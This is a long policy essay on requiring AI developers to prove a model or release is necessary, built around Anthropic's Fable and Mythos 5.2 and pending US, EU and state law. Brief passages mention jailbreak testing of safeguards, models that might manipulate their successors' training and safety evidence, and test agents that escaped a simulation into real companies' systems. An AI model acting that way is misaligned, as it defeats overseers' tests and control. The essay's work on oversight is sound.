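A regulator can avoid the problem by examining something narrower than the whole model: each dangerous capability, group of users or method of release, or the improvement over the previous model. Claude Fable 5.2 is a good case for trying all four because it has a second version, Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos.

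#### Each dangerous capability

For example, the developer would have to show why users need the model's skill at breaking into computers. Most users don't need it, and Anthropic blocks it in Fable. When separate AI systems called classifiers detect a risky request, a weaker model usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* names Opus 4.8 as the usual substitute for cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 for biology requests.

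The blocking has little effect on other users. In the first version, launched in June 2026, the classifiers switched models in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On one test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent.

This approach works less well when the same skill can be used for both good and harm. Mythos 5 was good at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That helps scientists design gene therapies, but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The regulator also has to name a capability before it can ask about it, so it will miss any that testers have not found.

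#### Each group of users

An official can examine the purpose of a gene therapy laboratory, so it helps to ask who needs the risky skill. In 2024 Anthropic planned to vet partners on their trustworthiness and on how beneficial their use would be. The second criterion is close to the purpose question in a necessity burden. When it launched Mythos 5, the company planned a programme that would give selected biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones, so that they would get only the risky skill their work required.

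For the 5.2 model, this approach gives clear answers about specialists but none about the general public, because nobody can list all the public's purposes. A developer that vets its own customers also has a conflict of interest, since it sells them access. The only security engineer at a small hospital may need Mythos as much as a bank does but have no time to apply for access.

#### Each way of releasing the model

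A developer can keep a model in-house, give it to selected partners, or offer it to everyone through its own servers with safeguards. It can also publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run and alter it. The developer would have to show what each wider release achieves that the narrower one does not. To do this, it would need to list enough of the uses that the narrower release would rule out, but not every use of the model.

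Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure firms in April 2026. It considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a wider release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), but it released Fable 5 to the public less than three months later. Under a necessity burden, Anthropic would have had to show that ordinary users benefited substantially from the public release and that the classifiers kept the added risk low. The same evidence could not justify publishing the weights, because anyone with them could run the model without the classifiers.

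A developer can also withdraw a model that it hosts, whereas no government can recall published weights. Three days after the June launch, a US export control directive led Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored access to both, though at first only a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

#### The step up from the previous model

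The regulator could instead accept the previous model as given and make the developer justify only the improvement. These are some of the scores that Anthropic published in November:

| Test | Fable or Mythos 5.2 | Fable or Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | 49.1% | 32.4% | 45.5% |
| Knowledge work (Remote Labor Index) | 41.3% | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| Cybersecurity (CyScenarioBench) | 76.3% | 61.7% | 67.6% |
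| Protein design | 85.1% | 79.1% | 82.6% |

The last two rows are for Mythos and for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards.

The new model scores 16.7 points higher than Fable 5.1 on coding, but only 3.6 points higher than Opus 5.5, which Anthropic also sells and recommends as the starting point for most everyday work. On knowledge work, it scores at least 20 points higher than either model. If the new model had to beat existing models by 5 points to count as necessary, an official would conclude that some knowledge work requires it but coding does not. Because the choice of comparison can decide the result, the developer should have to compare the new model with every model it already offers.

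This approach also takes the old model's risk as given. If each release is allowed to add 10 per cent to the risk, ten releases can multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, even though no single increase looks large. Measuring every release against the same baseline prevents this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a fixed baseline in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

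How a model is released is the best basis for a rule, because there is nearly always a narrower release to compare with. Within each release, the official can look at capabilities and groups of users. For the 5.2 model, Anthropic would have to justify giving everyone access to its coding skills and, separately, giving vetted defenders access to its hacking skills. The improvement over the previous model is more useful for deciding when a developer must file a new application.

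### Safer versions of the same model

An outside bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours testing Fable and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that lets a user act as if the model's safeguards were absent. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people using them.

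The first safeguards were also broader than necessary, which Anthropic accepted in order to release sooner. In June, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the biology-related switches by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. An official comparing the two versions in June would therefore have overestimated how much usefulness users must give up for safety, and might have approved the riskier version for health questions that the safer one could handle by August.

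#### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and for some of them removed text related to biological threats from the data first. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and showed no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

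They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 more steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models that had been through existing methods of suppressing knowledge after training. This matters most for open-weight models, because their users can retrain them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes filtering as promising for such models.

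The result has limits, since the models were far smaller than frontier models. A filtered model could also still use dangerous information it was given, for instance through a search tool, so filtering protects less when the model runs an agent with web access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that one attempt at filtering proved ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Comparisons are difficult because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed. No one knows how much dangerous knowledge a model can work out from harmless text.

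Larger models may be easier to protect by filtering their training data. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. In models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced the unwanted ability more as the models grew, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Hacking would probably be harder to filter out than virology, because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

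Filtering takes dangerous knowledge away from vaccine researchers as well as terrorists. A newer technique avoids this by confining that knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then delete that part before a general release and keep the full model for trusted users.

Under the rule suggested in the third section, a safer version counts as available if the developer can produce it by switching features off. Deleting part of a finished model would meet that test, but filtering its training data would not, because filtering has to happen before training. An official who first sees the model at release could get a filtered version only by ordering a new training run, so the developer would have to consider filtering, and explain any decision against it, before training starts.

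### The argument that rivals will release anyway

Developers can argue that holding back a model is pointless if others will soon offer the same thing. This argument mixes a claim about marginal risk, that the release would add little to the risk from systems already available, with a claim about competitive need, that the developer must release the model to keep up with its rivals.

Marginal risk is relevant to the fourth question of a necessity burden, whether the residual risk is worth accepting. An official can get evidence of marginal risk by comparing what testers achieve with the new model and with existing systems. Competitive need concerns only the developer's own position, so, like profit, it should not count as the purpose of a release.

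#### How long holding back would help

Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones in early December. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If those gaps persist, refusing a release would delay wide access to a capability by only months.

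Releasing a model can also shorten the time before competitors match it. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to train competing models on Claude's answers, so holding back a model might delay its imitators too. A delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it to repair software. It helps less against biological weapons, because countries need longer to stockpile vaccines and protective equipment.

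#### Why the argument would justify every firm

Take a made-up example in which five firms have each built a new kind of model. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent if none of them releases it, 4 per cent if one does, 4.9 per cent if four do and 5 per cent if all five do. Each firm can take the other four releases as given and truthfully say that its own adds only 0.1 percentage points. If the regulator allows any release that adds less than 0.5 points, all five pass. Together they raise the risk by 4 points, even though their separate additions sum to only 0.5.

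Each firm can reply that holding back alone would reduce the risk only from 5 to 4.9 per cent. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

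The firms' reply is a good argument against expecting one firm to hold back voluntarily, but a much weaker one against a rule that binds all five. The regulator could decide the five applications together and compare five releases with none. But if it had authority over only two of the firms, refusing both would reduce the risk by just 0.25 points, and the reply would be nearly as strong against the rule as against voluntary restraint.

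#### Choosing what to compare with

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises judging an increase in risk against an "appropriate" base case. The regulator should choose that case, because a developer gains from picking a dangerous one that makes its own model look safer by comparison. The base case should include only systems that people can already get, not releases expected from rivals. The third section likewise left out safer models that do not exist yet.

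Comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as the best models of 2023, would stop firms from citing one another's releases to justify their own. But once somebody has published the weights of an equally dangerous model, refusing another would burden the applicant and do little for safety. The regulator could use the fixed baseline to decide how much risk the industry may create, and a comparison with currently available models to decide whether refusing a particular application would help.

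### The argument from benefits

#### Defenders

People who defend computer systems need a model as capable as the ones attackers will soon have. This supports giving defenders the model early, but not releasing it to everyone at the same time, because attackers would then get it too. Anthropic started with defenders through Project Glasswing, which it later extended to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

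The objection is that most defenders will never be in such a programme. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may not have heard of it. If attackers catch up in six or seven months, a programme that grows by 150 organisations at a time will miss most of the people who need it. That could justify wider access, but perhaps only to a tool that finds and repairs flaws in the user's own code. Even that tool carries some risk, because an attacker can pass off someone else's code as his own.

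#### Science

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its protein design experts had tested Mythos 5 on 14 protein targets. With design software but no human help, the model chose where a drug might bind, ran the tools and recovered from failures. It produced strong candidates for drug design for 9 of the 14 targets. The experts also used the model to speed up parts of the design process about tenfold. Anthropic was still investigating the candidates, and most drug candidates fail at a later stage.

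This result did not require releasing the model to the public. Anthropic's staff obtained it with the restricted version, and the public version could hardly have repeated it, since it passed most biology requests to a weaker model. The most capable model may soon have been unnecessary too, because in the November scores Opus 5.5, a later and cheaper model, came within 2.5 points of Mythos 5.2 at protein design. That doesn't prove Opus 5.5 would have succeeded with the same 14 targets, but if the developer had to prove necessity, it would have to try it.

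The case for general release is stronger for ordinary work. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had made a change throughout a codebase of 50 million lines in one day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Stripe had early access, but a small firm with old software usually gets a new model only when everyone does. Benefits of this kind justify general access to coding skill, but not to the skills that Fable blocks.

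### What the labs' own frameworks require

Large AI developers already publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's 34 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most avoided firm commitments on major decisions, using phrases such as "may consider". The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk, but none of the main headings is about proving that a release is necessary.

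Stelling and colleagues also warn that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

#### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

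Anthropic's earlier policy implied that it would stop developing or deploying a model if it could not keep the risk acceptable. The revised policy dropped this and moved the most demanding measures, such as security against theft by governments, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

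In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They were critical of the revision at first but came to prefer it to a promise that the company would probably not have kept. They argue that using the footnote would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They still object that Anthropic mostly assesses itself.

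One reason Anthropic (2026) gave for the revision was that testing had not settled how risky its models were. The models had passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models were available by the time it finished. A developer in that position would not meet a burden of persuasion, at least on the biological skills in question. Under its own policy, Anthropic could decide for itself, and it added safeguards and went ahead.

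#### The policy since July 2026

The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 requires each report to explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks, and why, which is the fourth question of a necessity burden. The policy does not require the company to show that a weaker model or a narrower release would fail to provide the same benefits.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each report. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve it. This makes the argument harder to use, but everyone who has to agree is part of Anthropic's own governance. The policy requires an outside review only if the trust requests one, or if a very capable model is involved and the public report leaves out important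 information.

Two other promises come closer to what a necessity burden would demand. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it if it can do so at similar or lower cost, though it will not necessarily delay a release. And if Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that could automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. Under this second promise, Anthropic could not use competition to justify releasing such a model while clearly ahead. But it will seldom be clearly ahead. In the November scores, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was ahead of Fable 5.2 on a test of business tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was close behind it on several others.

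### Models used only inside the lab

A model can do damage before anyone applies to release it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that outsiders could steal a model that a lab is using internally, or the lab's staff could misuse it. A sufficiently powerful model might escape human control during training.

Suppose a lab uses a new model for four months before applying to release it. The review covers none of those months. If the regulator refuses, customers can't have the model, but the lab can keep using it for research, perhaps to build a stronger one.

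The evidence may also be less reliable by then. Anthropic warns that models widely used inside AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate their successors' training and the evidence for their safety. A model might have helped write the tests that its developer submits with the application.

In one respect, need is easier to judge inside a lab than at release, because the users are known and the jobs are limited. The lab can name the experiments it wants a model to run unsupervised, though "faster AI research" would be too broad a purpose. An official can then compare the new model with an older one, or with the same model under supervision, and review its permissions as they would for any other agent. But competitive pressure is also strongest inside the lab, because a model that speeds up research can help its owner build the next one before its rivals do.

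Anthropic's reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already reported on, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that an internal model qualifies. Williams and Freund welcome this, and wrote that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in a structured way. But the lab may start using such a model before the public learns of it.

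The burden of proving necessity would have to apply at two points before release. Before training, the developer would explain why the model's data needs to include any dangerous knowledge. Before wide internal use, it would justify the jobs and access it plans to give the model. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes similar checkpoints for an AI project run by the US government, with a board that could refuse to let the project train a new model or expand a system's permissions.

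Testing needs an exception, because a lab has to run a model to find out what it can do. The exception should cover only a small team working in a closed environment for a fixed period. Otherwise, a lab could describe months of ordinary research as testing. The lab should also have to check that the environment is closed, for the reasons given in the last section.

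## Reviewing applications and enforcing the answer

Anyone checking that a test environment is closed needs access to it, the skill to test it and the legal power to act on the result. A body that reviews claims of need must have all three at every stage. As of early December 2026, no public body in the United States has all three for AI. Several bills would create such a body, and the European Commission has had some of the powers since August.

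### The stages of a review

Suppose the company from the first section applies to keep its ledger agent's write access to the billing databases.

#### Receiving the application

An official checks that the application answers the four questions with figures, and sends it back if it doesn't. This takes few staff, but the law has to treat an incomplete application as if it had never been filed. Otherwise firms can gain time by filing a poor one, as some may have done under REACH.

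The closest American proposal would require registration. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would bar developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years from operating a frontier model without a current statement on file at the Commerce Department. The statement would name the developer's owners and contacts. The developer would also have to publish a separate report by the day of release giving the model's intended use, which would partly address the question of purpose.

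#### Checking the evidence

The official needs access to the agent's logs and the staff who run it, and a way to repeat the company's tests. Suppose the company says that the agent only ever corrects formatting errors. If the official checks 300 randomly chosen changes from the log and finds no exceptions, the 3/n rule from the second section implies that fewer than about 1 per cent of all changes are exceptions. A log of 15,000 changes could still include up to about 150 exceptions, so the official needs software that searches the whole log to find rare but serious errors.

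The July bill would give this work to "independent verification organisations", private bodies that the Commerce Department would license and the largest developers would have to hire. The organisations could see unredacted records and question staff, and would have to report any limit on their access. Senator Adam Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) argues for monitors inside the companies. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, even though the bill bars payment that depends on the findings. The regulator could remove much of that incentive by assigning the auditors and billing the developer.

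#### Asking outsiders about alternatives

The regulator would publish the stated purpose and the risky feature, then give competitors, researchers and affected people perhaps 30 days to suggest safer alternatives. The European Chemicals Agency already runs an eight-week consultation of this kind. The July bill has no such stage, and it exempts assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests. Developers must publish a redacted copy, but outsiders can't suggest alternatives if the redactions hide what the system is for.

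#### Deciding by a deadline

The law has to specify what happens when officials miss the deadline. If it approves undecided applications automatically, an understaffed regulator will let through systems it has never examined, and if it rejects them automatically, the regulator will block useful ones. The read-only access suggested in the fifth section avoids both results for the ledger agent, and the company could ask a court to order a decision.

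The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that a proposed federal check before release would be only as binding as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing group, allows. The institute adds that because there are only about five frontier labs, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

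Reviewing deployers is a bigger job. The example in the second section produced 1,080 filings and about 130 full cases from 10,000 deployments. If a filing takes two working days to review and a full case takes 60, the regulator needs about 10,000 working days a year, or 45 reviewers. If all 10,000 deployers had to prove need, it would need about 2,700 reviewers.

#### Attaching conditions

An official might grant write access on the condition that it has a spending limit and a clerk approves any change above $1,000. The July bill allows restrictions of this kind, through orders that can cover particular users, purposes, channels of access or missing safeguards. But the government could issue these orders only in an emergency, when it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

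#### Monitoring and reopening

The regulator needs incident reports and an automatic record of changes to the agent's permissions. The July bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and summarise the risks of their internal models every three months. A separate bill, described in Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), would require leading companies to build the means to shut down, slow or suspend their models. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raises the practical question of whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure.

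A verification organisation that found its earlier approval was no longer valid would have to report this within seven days. If deployers must prove that their AI is necessary, the regulator should also reopen a case when a safer alternative reaches the market.

Reviewing applications and enforcing the answers requires an office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists what the bill expects of the new Commerce unit, including licensing the verifiers, reading every incident report, defining which changes to a model are substantial and advising on emergency orders. The bill does much less to set up the unit itself.

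### Who would carry the burden under the American bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft of its own.

| Proposal | Who must show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
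|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | The developer must meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous | Depends on how the standards treat doubt |
| MONITOR Act | The developer must get approval before release | The model stays unreleased |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer must have its safeguards assessed, and the government must find a danger before it halts a model | The model stays in use |
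| Anthropic's draft | The government must convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays in use |

None of these proposals, in the published descriptions or the July text, makes a developer prove need.

#### The SAFE AI Act

Government testers would work inside AI companies and examine models before both internal use and release. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into building new models, and require developers to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

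The power over human oversight is the best place to add a requirement to prove necessity. CAISI could set a default, such as human approval of each experiment above a certain size, and allow less oversight only if the developer proved that its research required it.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Celeste Maloy, one of the sponsors, says companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use, which is a duty to prove safety. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after passage, or in July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

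#### The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts

MONITOR is the only one of the three with full licensing. It relies on independent verification organisations for the testing, as FRONTIER does.

The July version of FRONTIER comes closer to the fourth question of a necessity burden. It counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require the developer to compare the model with a safer version. Suppose, in invented units, that a model has benefits of 100 and a risk of 40, while a safer version has benefits of 98 and a risk of 5. The riskier model passes because 100 is more than 40, even though its net benefit is 60 and the safer version's is 93.

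The July text also lets officials raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model, but gives them no power to lower it. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and the regulator could not adjust it to include them.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The three current bills leave stronger state laws in place, but the June draft that preceded FRONTIER would have overridden many of them. Bullock (2026) thought in *Congress Should Do Something* that this made an otherwise good draft worse than nothing.

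#### Anthropic's draft

According to Bloomberg, the catastrophic risk in Anthropic's draft bill must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticizes the draft for not requiring the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

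In terms of the L/(L + B) rule, the court would have to count B but would not have to count L. It could still weigh the danger when deciding whether an imminent risk exists, but the wording favours the developer. Evaluators could also certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the least demanding audit. Anthropic has said it will revise the part that overrides state law.

Who has to go to court matters almost as much as the legal standard. In September, three senators were discussing a plan that would let the government block certain unsafe models, and the company would have to sue to reverse the decision (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to sue, and the model would stay available until the government won.

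### What the White House requires before a release

The June executive order disclaims any licensing of frontier models, but in practice developers show new models to officials and may have to wait before release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) sets out the sequence. The export controls on Fable and Mythos came on 12 June, ten days after the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

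SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) describes an invitation made in early August. The White House reportedly declined to publish the final version of the framework, so outsiders can't tell who bears the burden of proof or what counts as enough evidence. Officials insisted on a narrower release of GPT-5.6 for a time, but nothing public suggests that OpenAI had to prove the wider release was necessary.

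Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that six companies signed a plan in September for independent audits and stronger internal controls. On 3 December, the companies and the president's AI task force set deadlines for four of the plan's goals, which remain nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that misses a deadline would therefore break its promise without breaking the law. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

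### What the EU can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through an interface or its source code, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before release. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission steps in if it finds they haven't. The provider does bear the burden in one respect, because it must offer substantiated arguments to rebut the Act's presumption about models above the computing threshold. A legislature could likewise presume that a permission is unnecessary until the deployer shows otherwise.

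The Next Web reported in October 2026 that lawyers disagree about whether these rules cover a lab's internal tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". In the July incidents, agents under test reached real companies' systems, so their surroundings were real. But the Act defines real-world testing of AI systems as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data on the system's intended purpose, and an accidental escape from a simulation fits that definition poorly.

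The exclusion would leave a serious gap in a necessity burden, which the last section argued has to apply before training and before wide internal use. A drafter could close the gap by excluding only tests whose isolation the lab has checked. A test that reached the internet by mistake would then no longer be excluded.

### A year of compulsory disclosure in California

California's SB 53 shows how hard it is to enforce even a duty to disclose. The law, which passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models before release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

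*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Legislators who act early may entrench bad rules, but waiting leaves people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the evidence and allows the government to verify it. The report concludes that, after a year, California still has to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

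The second problem comes partly from how an incident is defined. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that breaks out of a test and into another company's servers usually injures nobody, so its developer may not have to report it as a loss of control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June federal draft dropped the actual-harm requirement, and the July FRONTIER text also leaves it out.

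A dispute involving OpenAI shows the trouble with letting firms write their own standards. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework promised. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. An applicant that wrote its own definition of "necessary" could likewise claim that the wording was ambiguous to avoid having to meet it.

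New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups the three states' laws together as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California is already considering going further. In November, state recommendations included baseline standards that the state itself would set.

### Whether anyone could enforce a duty to prove need

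#### Firms hold the evidence

Missing evidence counts against an applicant with the burden of persuasion, but a company can still leave out unfavourable results. The duty to file those results, described in the second section, works only if someone can catch a company that breaks it. The law therefore also needs inspections, protection for whistleblowers and penalties for false statements.

The July FRONTIER text sets penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A developer that barely qualifies for outside verification, with revenue of $5 billion over three years, takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine would be more than a fifth of its daily revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, it would be under 1 per cent. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue would cost that company $1.5 billion, or more than four years of the maximum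 American daily fine.

#### Models change faster than reviews

Aviation has the best-developed system for overseeing a product after approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design, and the manufacturer then needs approval for changes, with a simpler procedure for minor ones. If one aircraft reveals a dangerous fault, the agency can order every owner of that type of aircraft to fix it.

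Approvals for AI agents could follow the same pattern. The minor changes approved in advance, as suggested in the sixth section, could include model updates that pass an agreed set of tests. If an incident at one company led to a correction, others with the same arrangement would have to make it too. Approvals would expire after perhaps a year.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can fail. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing's safety analysis had listed 0.6 degrees as the most that the flight-control software could move part of the tail at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees without updating the analysis that went to the FAA, which had left much of the checking to Boeing. Two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had in effect expanded the software's permissions after review, so a regulator of AI agents would have to compare live permissions with the approved ones itself.

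#### Nobody can recall published weights

The July FRONTIER text extends an emergency order to modified versions of a model and to people who knowingly act together with its developer. Someone who merely downloaded the weights is neither the developer nor a partner, and may live in another country, so enforcement has to happen before the weights are published. The bill lists releasing weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment, and the developer could justify the wider release at the same time.

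This doesn't solve the problem of model weights that a foreign developer publishes. A regulator can still stop local companies from using them in risky deployments, but criminals could run them at home.

#### Developers can move abroad

A rule can apply where a firm sells its product, regardless of where it trains its models. The EU's AI Act covers foreign providers that put models on the European market, so a developer that moves abroad to escape it must also give up its European customers. Deployers are even easier to reach, since a phone company, for example, can move its AI agent abroad but not its local customers.

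Enforcement is weakest for internal use, because a lab could train a model overseas and use it there for research without selling anything. Only the host country or an international agreement could regulate that lab.

### Legal limits on the reviewer

#### Free speech

American courts are most suspicious of licensing when it applies to publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema manager in Baltimore showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction and held that a censor must promptly go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, and may hold it back only briefly in the meantime. A requirement to prove necessity would put the burden of proof on the publisher instead.

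Software can count as speech. When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, the US government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled 2–1 that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on publication, partly because it set no firm time limits and did not provide for adequate court review. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government then loosened its rules, so the courts never settled the question.

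In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but allowed more regulation of what it does when a computer runs it. On that reasoning, a rule about an agent's access to bank accounts should be fairly safe, since moving money expresses nothing. A rule about a chatbot's answers is more open to challenge, and a rule about publishing weights is probably the most open. For weights, a drafter could make the developer produce its evidence of need but require the government to go to court within a few weeks and persuade a judge. This would shift part of the burden from the developer to the government, but the rule would be more likely to survive.

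#### Proportionate demands

The regulator should also have to show that its own demands are necessary. The first section's definition of necessity comes from *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a 2026 *Science* article, which proposed it for testing such demands. An official who asked for a copy of a model's weights would have to explain why testing the model on the developer's own servers would not be enough.

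The cost of applying also matters. A REACH application costs about €200,000, several times the $50,000 that the ledger company lost in the runaway loop. For an agent of that size, the official should accept a few pages and a log as the application.

#### Regulatory capture

Large developers have asked for some of these rules, so critics suspect them of wanting to shut out competitors. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI once openly advocated licensing powerful models. In September 2026 the company asked Congress for mandatory testing and checks before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

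The charge is weak against a rule that covers only the largest developers. FRONTIER would require outside verification of developers that had spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so start-ups would be exempt. The charge is stronger against a rule making deployers prove necessity, because it would cover many small firms.

Companies can also influence a regulator through its staff, because the people who understand frontier models mostly work for the firms that build them or may soon do so. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the California office that receives incident reports. Waiting periods between jobs would help but would also make it harder to hire experts.

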